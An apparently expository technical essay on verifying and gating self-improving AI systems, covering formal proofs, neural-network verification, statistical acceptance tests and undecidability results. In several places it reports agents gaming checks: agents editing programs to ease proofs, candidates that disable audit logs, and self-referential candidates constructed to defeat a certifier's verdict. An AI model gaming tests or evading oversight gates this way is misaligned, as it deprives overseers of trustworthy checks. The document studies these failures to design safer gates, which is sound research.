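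In the Dafny task, the theorem guarantees only that the output has no edit the comparison tool can detect. Banerjee and colleagues report that agents had changed the starting values of variables to make programs easier to prove, and that earlier tools, which compared text, missed these edits. Their tool compares the structure of the two programs. If it still misses some kinds of edit, a self-improvement loop would tend to keep the agents that exploit them.

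A false axiom can do wider damage because the verifier reasons from it. One axiom for the formula task is that for any $x$ up to 1, a higher power of $x$ is never larger than a lower one. This is true between 0 and 1 but false for −2, whose square is 4. The error does no harm in the example above, where $x$ is never negative. In a task with negative inputs, the verifier could use the axiom to approve a formula that breaks the specification, unless another rule excluded those inputs.

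A contract may also cover too little. The customer-service policy determines whether each tool call is allowed, given the calls before it. SEVerA failed 18 of the 38 airline tasks without breaking a rule, so an agent can follow the policy and still not help the customer. The contracts also don't limit how much time or money an agent uses.

The method works only where there is an acceptable fallback. Returning a program unchanged is always allowed, and refusing a request usually is. But a controller that is landing an aircraft cannot return its input and stop. It needs a fallback that can land the aircraft, and someone has to prove that it works.

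### Compilers that compile themselves

The planner that designs the agents in SEVerA does not redesign itself, but compilers have long helped produce their own successors. A compiler translates code that people write into instructions that a processor can run, and many compilers can translate their own source code. This makes them convenient for studying safe self-improvement, and formal-methods researchers have already proposed using them for this purpose.

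The safety condition is unusually clear. Let $\mathrm{run}(P,x)$ be the output of program $P$ on input $x$. A compiler $C$ is correct if, for every program $P$ and every input $x$,

$$\mathrm{run}(C(P),x)=\mathrm{run}(P,x)$$

Suppose the compiler $C_0$ is correct. Its developers write the source code $S$ of an improved compiler and prove that $S is correct. They then use $C_0$ to translate $S$ into an executable program $C_1$. Because $C_0$ is correct, $C_1$ does exactly what $S$ specifies, so $C_1$ is also a correct compiler and can translate the next version. By induction, every compiler in the series is correct as long as the developers prove each new source correct.

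Repeatedly translating the same source soon stops helping. If $C_1$ translates $S$, the result $C_2$ may run faster than $C_1$, but both carry out the same translation, so when $C_2$ translates $S$ it produces another copy of $C_2$. Further progress needs new source code or a compiler that searches. A searching compiler could try many translations within a time limit and keep the fastest. A faster version of it would try more translations in the same time, and so might produce a still faster successor. The proposal therefore calls for a verified compiler that searches a large space of programs on many processors at once. Existing verified compilers do little of this. CakeML can compile itself with a proof, whereas CompCert, the best-known verified compiler, translates C but is written in another language, so it cannot compile itself.

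CryptOpt, a tool for cryptographic code, makes random changes to a program, times each version on a real processor and keeps the fastest. A separate, verified checker then has to prove that this version computes the same function as the original, so nobody needs to trust the search. The guarantee would be the same if a language model suggested the changes.

A compiler can also pass a hidden flaw from version to version. In 1984, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that inserts a backdoor into a login program and copies the code that does this into every new version of itself. The source code of both programs looks clean, so a proof about the source would miss the flaw. An attempt to prove that the compiled login program does what its source specifies would fail, because the compiler added a backdoor that is not in the source.

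Even a correct compiler can leak secrets. Any program has many correct translations, and a compiler that serves several customers could choose among them in a way that reveals one customer's code to another. The time it takes to compile could also leak information. To prevent this, the specification must also limit what information may influence the choice of translation and the compile time.

The analogy works best for changes that are meant to preserve behaviour. If a self-improving system speeds up its harness or the code that runs its model, a gate can require proof that the new code computes the same results as the old. But the DGM improved mostly by adding new behaviour, such as attempting a task several times and choosing the best attempt. The new program is then not supposed to match the old one, so someone has to state which properties it must preserve, which raises the difficulties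 of formalising harm again.

### What can be proved about the weights themselves

SEVerA checks a model's outputs but not its weights. Researchers in neural-network verification try to prove properties of the network itself. A typical problem specifies a network, a region of possible inputs and a condition on the outputs. The verifier must prove that the condition holds for every input in the region or find a counterexample. For example, the region might contain every version of a stop-sign photograph in which each pixel differs from the original by at most one level of brightness, and the condition might be that the network recognises the stop sign.

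Many verifiers work out upper and lower bounds for one layer after another. Take a very small network that computes

$$y=\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$$

for $x$ between −1 and 1. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so a simple verifier concludes that $y$ is at most 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two terms are never positive together. To prove that $y$ stays below 1.5, the verifier can split the problem at zero. If $x$ is positive, the second term vanishes and $y$ is at most 1, and the same reasoning covers negative $x$. Splitting makes the bounds precise, but a network with $k$ such terms may need up to $2^k$ cases. The best tools combine tighter bounds with a careful choice of where to split.

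The annual competition for these tools has grown. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven teams and 30 benchmarks, up from eight teams and 25 benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Second place in 2026 went to a verifier that two researchers created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so AI may make proof tools much easier to build. Verifiers can have bugs, so the competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. Some problems also have hidden counterexamples to catch tools that wrongly report a proof.

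The competition's largest network, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters. The problems set for this network concern changes to the pixels of particular images, sometimes just one pixel. Another type of problem, used in one benchmark, is to determine whether a controller is safe in every state within its operating limits, but the networks in that benchmark have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. A gate for a self-improving system would usually need this broader guarantee, because a guarantee that holds only near a few chosen inputs gives little assurance about the rest.

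Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are especially hard to verify. The two in the competition's dedicated transformer benchmark have about 70,000 parameters each, only two or three layers, and a simpler replacement for one standard component. They classify about 60% of small images correctly.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this has drawbacks. One such image classifier was right on 83.5% of test images, but a leading verifier could guarantee the answer against slight changes to the image for only 66.0%. Across six networks of this kind, 2,994 of 60,000 checks had no result after 1,000 seconds each. A gate that rejects candidates whose checks have no result would therefore reject some good ones.

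The competition's closest benchmark to chatbot safety includes the task of recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small classifier with about 4,000 parameters then uses them to label the sentence. The verifier tries to prove that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in a box around the numbers for a sentence and a set of its paraphrases. The proof does not cover the language model, which may map a new paraphrase to a point outside the box.

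Rounding also complicates verification, because many methods assume exact arithmetic but computers round their results. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property while another "disproved" it, and both could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, the input of a counterexample must lie exactly within the stated limits. If the output misses its limits by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample still earns full points but does not count against a tool that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues note that the verdict on a borderline case can still depend on the software that runs the network.

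The competition's new specification language can express properties that involve more than one network. A gate could use it to require that a candidate's outputs stay within a fixed distance of the incumbent's for every input in a region. This would suit a small controller that retrains itself. A verifier can also certify a whole range of weights at once. The next section describes a version that accepts any update inside a ball around trusted weights.

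Large language models are hard to verify for reasons besides their size. A proof about inputs close to a known one covers small changes to an image well, but a dangerous prompt may not resemble any prompt the developers have considered. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about $10^{94}$ possible 20-token prompts. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* warns that the input space may be too large to search thoroughly enough to find every catastrophic behaviour. A proof would make this search unnecessary, but it needs a precise condition on the output, and "harmless" is too vague to be one. For an agent, the proof would also have to cover whole sequences of actions, because the agent's outputs affect its later inputs.

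A self-improving system would have to repeat this verification after every update, because the verifier calculated its bounds from the old weights. A guard like SEVerA's can remain valid when the weights change, but only for properties that a program can check in the output. For any other property that new weights might change in a large model, the gate has to run the candidate and rely on tests.

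## What can be guaranteed when the check is a test and not a proof?

A test cannot rule out mistakes, but it can limit how often a gate makes them. The designer chooses an acceptable probability of error, and the gate accepts a candidate only when the evidence is strong enough to keep the probability of error within that limit. The limit holds only if the proposer has not seen the test cases and those cases resemble the situations the system will face in use.

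### Testing a constraint on held-out data

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, describe a general method of this kind. They call programs that follow it Seldonian algorithms, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a function $g$ that measures some undesirable behaviour, scaled so that any value above zero is unacceptable, and a maximum probability of failure $\delta$. If $a(D)$ is the solution that algorithm $a$ returns from data $D$, the algorithm must satisfy

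$$\Pr\bigl(g(a(D))\le 0\bigr)\ge 1-\delta$$

Only the sample $D$ is random here. With $\delta=0.05$, the algorithm may return an unacceptable solution for at most 5% of the samples it might have received.

The algorithm splits its data in two and uses the first part to choose a promising candidate. It then tests the candidate on the second part by calculating an upper limit on $g$ that holds with the required confidence. It returns the candidate if that limit is zero or less, and otherwise returns "No Solution Found".

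Suppose a user wants a violation rate of at most 5%, and a candidate violates the constraint in 20 of 1,000 held-out cases. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one, adds

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

to the measured rate of 2%. With $\delta=0.05$ and $n=1{,}000$, this is 3.9 percentage points. The upper limit is then 5.9%, so the algorithm rejects the candidate. If the candidate had the same measured rate over 2,000 cases, the limit would be 4.7% and it would pass. A rejection may therefore mean only that there is too little data.

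Thomas and colleagues tried the method on the exam scores and later grades of 43,303 Brazilian students. Standard algorithms predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The gap was about 0.3 points on a four-point scale, according to UMass' *AI Safety*, the team's introduction to its work. The Seldonian versions kept it within the 0.05 that the researchers had specified. In a second experiment, algorithms adjusted insulin doses for simulated diabetes patients. A standard algorithm often proposed settings that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalized it. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data.

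Some of these algorithms rely on approximations, such as treating an average as normally distributed, so their stated error rates are not exact. Thomas and colleagues also say that the method does not address harmful behaviour that the user never thought of.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) extends the safety test to models that learn from people's ratings. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) argues that a Seldonian algorithm can certify its own solutions but cannot regulate one that another algorithm has already trained. This limitation matters less for a gate, which needs only the safety test and can apply it to any candidate whose proposer has not seen the held-out data.

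### The cost of ruling out rare harms

Rare harms need far more data than these examples. Suppose a gate requires $n$ independent trials without a single violation. A candidate that violates the constraint with probability $p$ in each trial passes with probability $(1-p)^n$. To establish with 95% confidence that $p$ is below one in a million, $n$ must be large enough that a candidate with exactly that rate would pass no more than 5% of the time:

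$$(1-10^{-6})^n\le 0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 20}{10^{-6}}\approx 3{,}000{,}000$$

Running about 3 million trials at one per second takes 35 days for each candidate. If one violation is allowed, the test needs about 4.7 million trials. Testers can find failures faster by choosing inputs they expect to be dangerous, but the result no longer estimates the violation rate in ordinary use.

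### An error budget for repeated attempts

A self-improving system also has to pass the check many times. If each test wrongly accepts a useless candidate 5% of the time, then testing 80 useless candidates, one for each iteration of the DGM's main run, has a 98% chance of wrongly accepting at least one. Reusing test data makes this worse, because the proposer can learn which changes happen to do well on those data.

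Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, address both problems. In place of the original Gödel machine's proof, their gate needs statistical evidence that the candidate scores higher than the incumbent. The proposer can use development data as it likes. Once it has chosen a candidate, the gate fixes the candidate, the score and the test, and only then draws fresh data for confirmation. At attempt $k$, the test may wrongly accept with probability at most

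$$\alpha_k=\frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}=\delta\left(\frac1k-\frac1{k+1}\right)$$

With a total budget of $\delta=0.05$, the first attempt gets 0.025, the second 0.0083 and the tenth 0.00045. The intermediate terms cancel in the sum, so the total never exceeds $\delta$ however many attempts there are. Failed and interrupted attempts count too, and restarting the system must not reset the attempt count $k$.

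The proof is short. Let $H_k$ be the event that candidate $k$ is no better than the incumbent, and $A_k$ the event that the gate accepts it. A valid test ensures that both happen with probability at most $\alpha_k$, whatever happened in earlier rounds. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

$$P\Bigl(\bigcup_{k\ge1}(H_k\cap A_k)\Bigr)\le\sum_{k\ge1}\alpha_k\le\delta$$

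This step, the union bound, does not require the attempts to be independent, which is essential because each candidate depends on which earlier ones the gate accepted. If the score and the distribution of test tasks also stay the same, there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted change is a real improvement.

### How much evidence an improvement needs

The simplest version of the test runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same $n$ tasks, with each score between 0 and 1. If $\bar X$ is the average difference, the gate accepts when

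$$\bar X-\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\alpha_k)}{n}}>0$$

A candidate with a true gain of $\mu$ passes with probability at least $1-\beta$ if

$$n>\frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha_k)}+\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2$$

For a true gain of 0.05, a total error budget of 0.05 and a 90% chance of accepting the candidate ($\beta=0.1$), the first attempt requires $n = 800\times(1.92+1.52)^2$, or about 9,500 pairs of scores. The tenth requires $800\times(2.77+1.52)^2$, or about 14,700. The number grows slowly with $k$ but quickly as the gain shrinks, and a gain of 0.01 would need 25 times as many pairs. By comparison, the DGM scored its best agents on 200 SWE-bench tasks.

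Those figures are sufficient for this test, but other tests can need fewer comparisons. Wu and colleagues also describe one that can stop early. It tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit and bets a fraction $\lambda$ of the current total on the candidate in every comparison, so that a difference of $X_i$ multiplies the money by $1+\lambda X_i$. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the chance of ever reaching $1/\alpha_k$ units is at most $\alpha_k$. At the first attempt, the gate can therefore accept as soon as the gambler has 40 units, and with $\lambda=0.5$ ten straight wins are enough to get there.

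### Experiments with the Statistical Gödel Machine

In the first experiment, a program adjusted how finely it divided an interval when estimating integrals. Its score was the share of 36 integrals that it estimated to within a set tolerance. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds for each gate:

| Gate | Runs with a non-improving update | Final score | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
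| Quick screening on eight tasks | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screening, then a 5% test each time | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then the shared error budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Confirmation on fresh data clearly helped, but the shared budget did no better than a separate 5% test for each candidate. With a stricter tolerance, screening alone led to no mistakes, and the shared budget used three times as many comparisons to reach the same final score.

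The budget reduced errors in simulations that mixed helpful, useless and harmful changes. With the budget, between 0.15% and 0.20% of runs accepted at least one change that was not an improvement, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% with separate 5% tests. But almost all the errors it prevented were acceptances of changes that had no effect, and more good changes were rejected. When the largest available gain was 0.10, runs with the budget accepted an average of 0.32 good changes, compared with 1.30 with separate tests.

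The third experiment trained an image classifier. The proposer first lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. The gate compared the new model with its parent on 25,000 random draws from a fixed pool of images. Only the new model was right on 3,941 draws, and only the parent was right on 954, so the gate accepted the change. The next candidate gained 0.43 percentage points on the development images, but in the confirmation test only the candidate was right on 401 draws and only its parent on 405, so the gate rejected it. On a separate set of images, the rejected model was only 0.04 percentage points better than its parent.

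This run shows that the procedure works from end to end, but two attempts are too few to show how often it makes mistakes. Wu and colleagues also no longer count some results from their earlier experiments as certified improvements. In one of those, the average gain over 25 pairs of training runs was 2.35 percentage points, but the lower confidence limit was about −80.

### Making safety the score

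The certificate covers only the score the designer declares. Candidate A, which disables the audit log, scored 0.12 higher than the incumbent. If that is its true gain, about 1,640 pairs would give it a 90% chance of passing on the first attempt. Testing on more pairs would only raise that chance.

The score can be any number between 0 and 1, so a designer could give each trial a 1 if the system breaks no constraint and a 0 if it breaks any. The expected score is then one minus the violation rate, and the gate certifies that the candidate violates the constraints less often than the incumbent. But this rule also rejects a more capable candidate that is exactly as safe, and if the incumbent already has almost no violations, hardly any candidate could pass.

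Allowing each candidate to be slightly less safe than its parent would bring back the gradual decline described earlier. Feng and colleagues, whose work on updates to medical software preceded the Statistical Gödel Machine, call this "bio-creep". The gate can instead require evidence that the violation rate is below a fixed limit, such as 1%, and separate evidence that the fitness score has improved. The same union bound applies, because it needs only a limit on the chance of wrongly accepting each candidate. If the safety test allows no violations, it needs about 370 trials at the first attempt and 770 at the tenth. For a limit of one in a million, it needs about 3.7 million and 7.7 million trials.

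Even then, the guarantee does not account for the severity of violations. Wu and colleagues note that their result does not bound catastrophic losses, so a candidate could pass by replacing many trivial violations with a few disastrous ones. A designer who cares about severity has to test separately for severe violations, which are usually rare.

### A ceiling on what a classifier can accept

A strict error budget also costs good changes. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, tries to calculate how many. Let $\delta_n$ be the probability that the gate accepts the candidate at step $n$ if it is unsafe, and $\mathrm{TPR}_n$ (the true positive rate) the probability that it accepts the candidate if it is safe. Scrivens requires

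$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\delta_n<\infty\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\mathrm{TPR}_n=\infty$$

The first condition keeps the expected number of unsafe acceptances finite, even if every candidate is unsafe. The second lets the system keep accepting safe changes forever.

Scrivens considers gates that compute some features of a candidate and accept it if those features fall in a certain region. He calls these classifiers. If safe and unsafe candidates overlap in their features, then under fairly general conditions

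$$\mathrm{TPR}_n\le C\,\delta_n^{\,\beta}$$

where $C$ and $\beta$ depend on the overlap and $\beta$ is less than 1. (It is unrelated to the $\beta$ in the sample-size formula.) Suppose $\beta$ is 0.75 and the designer lets $\delta_n$ fall as $1/n^2$. The ceiling on $\mathrm{TPR}_n$ then falls as $1/n^{1.5}$, which has a finite sum, so the gate fails the second condition. Scrivens proves that this happens whenever $\delta_n$ falls at least as fast as $1/n^p$ for some $p$ above 1. He acknowledges that a classifier might meet both conditions if the error rate falls more slowly, for example as $1/(n\ln^2 n)$.

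There is also a version for a limited number of steps. Suppose the features amount to a single number that follows a normal distribution for both groups, with a standard deviation of 1 and means that differ by $\Delta$. Over $N$ steps with a total risk budget of $B$, the best classifier spreads the budget evenly and accepts at most

$$N\,\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(B/N)+\Delta\bigr)$$

safe candidates on average, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a separation of $\Delta=1$, a million steps and a budget of 1, each step can accept an unsafe candidate with a probability of one in a million. The threshold must then be 4.75 standard deviations above the unsafe average, which puts it 3.75 above the safe average. Even if all million candidates were safe, only about 87 would pass. A budget of 1 is not especially strict, either. If all the candidates were unsafe, there would still be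 a 63% chance of accepting at least one.

### The ball verifier

Scrivens contrasts this with a gate that accepts any small enough change to a trusted system. Suppose a controller steers a simulated robot and never comes closer than a margin $m$ to an obstacle in a fixed set of scenarios. Suppose also that changing its weights by a distance $x$ moves the robot's path by at most $Lx$. The number $L$ is called a Lipschitz constant. The gate accepts any new weights within a distance

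$$r=\frac{m}{L}$$

of the trusted ones. The path then moves by less than $m$, so the robot cannot hit an obstacle in those scenarios. The accepted weights form a ball with radius $r$, and checking a candidate means measuring one distance.

*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) tested this on a controller with 240 weights. The margin was 0.326 and the estimated constant was 44.57, which gave a radius of 0.0073. The gate accepted all 500 small random changes, and none was unsafe. Each check took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 milliseconds for a simulation. Scrivens also tested eighteen classifiers on the same controller, and none met both conditions. One that had labelled all its training examples correctly still accepted more than 50 unsafe candidates in 200 steps.

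A system that stays inside one ball cannot improve much, so Scrivens checks the best controller found so far in simulation and draws a new ball around it. On a simulated robot arm, ten successive balls raised the average reward by 4.3 points with no unsafe acceptances.

### Is the comparison fair?

For the million-step example, Scrivens compares the classifier's 87 acceptances with about 500,000 for the ball verifier. The 500,000 figure assumes changes so small that half of them land inside the ball. Scrivens tested the classifiers on changes about 30 times larger than those in the ball verifier's successful test. At that larger size, the ball verifier accepted no changes. Two other methods that could run the full simulation accepted 37 and 78 safe changes of that size in 200 steps, and no unsafe ones.

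The distinction between classifiers and verifiers is also less sharp than it sounds, because the ball verifier is itself a classifier whose features are the candidate's weights. The theorem does not apply to it, since safe and unsafe candidates do not overlap inside the ball. That is known only because someone has already established the margin and the constant. A gate can therefore accept changes without risk inside a region that someone has proved safe, but the result does not help find such a region for a property like honesty, for which nobody has a margin to measure.

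The ceiling also assumes that the gate has equally good evidence at every step. If the overlap comes from independent measurement errors, averaging 25 measurements raises the separation from 1 to 5, and the same formula then allows about 600,000 acceptances. Repetition does not help if the features do not capture what makes a candidate unsafe. Wu and colleagues prove a related limit: a gate that spreads a finite error budget over its attempts, and receives at most a fixed number of fresh win-or-lose results at each one, will almost certainly stop accepting candidates eventually. But the gate can be given more results at later attempts. To detect a gain of 0.05 at the thousandth attempt, their simplest test needs about 25,200 pairs, less than three times as many as at the first.

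The ball verifier's guarantee is often conditional too, because it depends on a correct value of $L$. In most of these tests, Scrivens estimated $L$ by trying random changes and multiplying the largest response by a safety factor. When he added obstacles to the robot-arm task, the verifier accepted six unsafe candidates in 400 checks in one of five runs. A correct constant would have prevented this. The constants he could prove correct were much larger and so gave smaller balls. For a controller with 17,408 weights, the radius shrank from 0.024 to 0.00003.

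For language models, all the radii are based on estimates. In a test on GPT-2, "safe" meant only that the model had not become more than twice as bad at predicting text. Scrivens also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps. The ball verifier accepted 158 of them without a full check, and the 42 full checks, which used ten adversarial prompts, found no problems. With 50 prompts, the model failed 20 of 49 full checks and was still failing at the end of training, so the gate did not achieve its purpose of producing a safe model. Scrivens presents this result as evidence that the mechanism works with any safety test, since the ball accepted a similar share of steps.

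### Limiting what the system can become

A system can also improve its test results by becoming flexible enough to fit the peculiarities of the test data. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) gives the example of a learner that separates two classes of points with a polynomial and may raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its results. Each increase looks justified, but with no limit on the degree, the learner can eventually fit any data, including pure noise.

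They measure flexibility by VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of models can label in every possible way. They prove that a self-modifying learner can be sure of learning from a finite sample, whatever the data distribution, only if the VC dimension of everything it might become has a fixed upper limit. Their two-gate rule enforces this. A new model must belong to a family, chosen in advance, whose VC dimension is at most $K$. Its error on validation data must also satisfy

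$$\hat R_V(h_{\text{new}})\le\hat R_V(h_{\text{old}})-(2\varepsilon_V+\tau)$$

Here $\varepsilon_V$ is the largest amount by which any measured error in the family is likely to differ from the true error, and $\tau$ is the smallest improvement worth having. The factor of 2 covers the case where the measured error is too high for the old model and too low for the new one. With $\varepsilon_V=0.02$ and $\tau=0.01$, a measured error of 0.30 must fall to 0.25 or lower. The old model's true error is then likely to be at least 0.28 and the new model's at most 0.27, an improvement of at least 0.01.

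Unlike the Statistical Gödel Machine, this gate can reuse its validation data, because $\varepsilon_V$ covers every model in the family at once. However, it needs a large sample. The error $\varepsilon_V$ shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{K/n}$, so $\varepsilon_V=0.02$ with $K=1{,}000$ requires on the order of 2.5 million examples. Large neural networks have far higher VC dimensions, which makes the rule impractical for them in this form. The rule also limits how many changes the system can make. If the error starts at 0.30, the best model in the family has an error of 0.10, and each accepted change must lower the error by at least 0.01, the system can accept at most 20 changes.

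The rule preserves the ability to learn, but it protects safety only if the error measure includes safety. The guarantee also no longer holds if the system can change the rule, a problem covered in a later section.

### Protecting what already works

An agent that edits its harness to fix failures may break tasks it used to get right. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, work out when the exchange is worthwhile. Let $Z$ be the share of tasks the current agent fails, $G$ the contribution of those tasks to the change in overall score, and $d$ the average size of the change, up or down, on tasks it used to get right. Then

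$$\text{overall gain}\ge G-(1-Z)\,d$$

If an agent fails 40% of its tasks, and a candidate has $G=0.10$ and $d=0.10$, the overall gain is at least $0.10-0.6\times0.10=0.04$. The researchers' gate estimates these quantities from validation tasks, allows for the error in each estimate, and accepts a candidate only if the guaranteed gain is still positive. (They also call this a two-gate rule, although it has no limit on VC dimension.)

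The rule assumes the worst about every permitted change, so it stops working for good agents. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of tasks and the rule permits $d$ to be as high as 0.15. The rule has to allow for a loss of 0.135, but even a perfect successor would gain only 0.10. It therefore rejects every candidate, including those that break nothing. Cai and colleagues propose a second rule that subtracts each candidate's measured losses, with an allowance for error. This rule can approve some of these improvements, but it needs more evaluations as the agent approaches a perfect score. In the worst case, halving the remaining gap at least doubles the minimum number needed for any reliable test.

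Their experiment shows that a cautious gate can reject many good changes. Three methods each produced 96 modifications to an agent that solves data-science coding problems. On separate tasks, 26% to 38% of the modifications met the target for improvement, though these estimates are very uncertain. The gate, which had 48 validation tasks for each decision, approved two of the 288. For one rejected modification, the estimated gain on failed tasks was 0.146, above the required 0.05, but the lower confidence limit was 0.038. Further runs supported a gain above 0.05.

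### Harmful updates and missed ones

*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures the same trade-off in agents that write themselves instructions for simulated trading. The researchers compared an open policy, which accepts updates freely, with a safeguarded policy, which accepts an update only if it improves results on validation tasks and causes no serious regression. They tested the candidate updates on trading episodes that neither policy had used. They classed an update as harmful if it made trading performance worse, so their figures do not count safety violations.

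| | Open | Safeguarded |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful updates accepted | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Improvements missed | 0% | 16.5% |
| Accepted updates that were improvements | 9.3% | 29.5% |
| Validation result agreed with later test | 56.9% | 55.8% |

The safeguards halved the rate of harmful updates, but the rate of missed improvements rose by almost three percentage points for every point that the harmful rate fell. This happened because validation results predicted later performance little better than a coin toss under either policy, as the last row of the table shows. The safeguards therefore reduced harm mainly by accepting fewer updates, not by recognising the bad ones. In a related comparison, agents with safeguards still performed better on average on both familiar and less familiar kinds of task, so for these agents the benefit of avoiding bad updates outweighed the improvements they missed.

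## Can any automatic gate accept every good modification and no bad one?

Statistical gates keep out bad changes partly by rejecting good ones. More data reduces that loss, but if a candidate can be any program, with no limit on how long it runs, no amount of evidence or computing power lets a gate accept every good change while still keeping out every bad one. The reason comes from Alan Turing's 1936 work on what computer scientists now call the halting problem. No program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

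### Rice's theorem

In the early 1950s, Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem concerns properties that some programs have and others lack, and that depend only on a program's behaviour, not on how its code is written. It states that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has such a property. The theorem applies to whether running some code could ever delete a file, but not to whether the code contains the word "delete", which a simple text search can find out.

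The proof shows that a perfect checker would solve the halting problem. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever skip a security-certificate check, the fault that Hyperagents passed on to its successors. For any program $M$, we could write a new program that runs $M$ without network access and, if $M$ halts, connects to a server without checking its certificate. The new program skips the check if and only if $M$ halts, so we could use the checker to determine whether $M$ halts. Turing proved that no program can do this for every $M$.

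It can be very hard to decide whether even a short program is safe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. There is no counterexample below $4\times10^{18}$, so the program would pass any practical test, but certifying it as safe would amount to proving the conjecture, which was still open when the paper appeared.

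*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out that Rice's theorem rules out only a method that works for every program, so answers about particular programs may still be possible.

### A candidate that does the opposite

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of reasoning to gates. They treat each version of the system as a program $p$ with a true score $J(p)$, which measures what the designer cares about, whether or not anyone can compute it. In their simplest example, $J(p)$ is 1 if $p$ eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise.

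Their gate, which they call a certifier, is a program $V$ that receives the incumbent $p$ and a candidate $q$, always stops, and returns 1 to accept or 0 to reject. The condition it checks is that the candidate has a higher true score:

$$\text{sound: } V(p,q)=1\Rightarrow J(q)>J(p)\qquad\quad \text{complete: } J(q)>J(p)\Rightarrow V(p,q)=1$$

Theorem 1 states that no certifier is both sound and complete. To prove it, take an incumbent that outputs 0, so that its true score is 0, and consider this candidate:

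```python
def candidate():
    if V(incumbent_code, candidate_code) == 1:
        return 0
    return 1
```

If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate outputs 0 and is not an improvement, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects it, the candidate outputs 1 and is an improvement, so the gate is not complete.

The candidate needs access to its own code. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such programs exist, and programmers have long written programs that print their own source. The gate can't judge the candidate by running it, because the candidate would call the gate, which would run the candidate again, without end. Since the gate has to stop, it must reach its verdict some other way, and the candidate then does the opposite.

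Cohen (1984) used this trick in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, describing a virus that runs a virus detector on itself and infects other programs only if the detector classifies it as harmless. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that, for a gate that judges one candidate at a time, their theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's. They show that their theorem holds for any true score that depends only on behaviour and takes at least two comparable values, so it does not require the odd-looking score in the example.

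### Searching, randomising and hiding

Theorem 2 also rules out a gate that only has to find one improvement whenever the proposer offers one, rather than judge every candidate. This holds even if the gate's search program can read the proposer's code. In the proof, the proposer offers one special candidate, followed by endless copies of the incumbent. The special candidate runs the search program on the proposer's code and outputs 0 if the search picks it, or 1 if it doesn't. If the search picks the special candidate, it accepts a candidate that is no better than the incumbent. If it picks a copy of the incumbent or nothing at all, the special candidate is a real improvement and the search has missed it.

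Randomness does not help either. Suppose a gate flips coins and, for every pair of programs, gives the wrong verdict with a probability of at most 1/3. If it always stops, only finitely many sequences of flips are possible for a given pair. With at most ten flips, for example, there are 1,024. An ordinary program could run the gate on every sequence, work out the exact probability of acceptance and accept whenever it is at least 1/2. That program would be a perfect gate without randomness, which Theorem 1 rules out. (The ceiling that Scrivens derived is a statistical counterpart, but it comes from overlap between safe and unsafe candidates and needs no self-reference.)

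Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for a proposer to construct the troublesome candidate, and the DGM's designers found this useful when they hid their detection code. But the guarantee covers all candidates, and the one that defeats the gate exists whether or not anyone can find it. The proposer can also learn to predict the gate from its acceptances and rejections. A gate that changes its behaviour over time has a different troublesome candidate in each state.

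### From improvement to safety

The same argument works for a safety constraint. Let $g$ be a program that always keeps its audit log and $b$ one that disables it. The candidate runs the gate on its own code, then behaves like $b$ if the gate accepts it and like $g$ if the gate rejects it. Either verdict is wrong, because an accepted candidate disables its log and a rejected one would have kept it.

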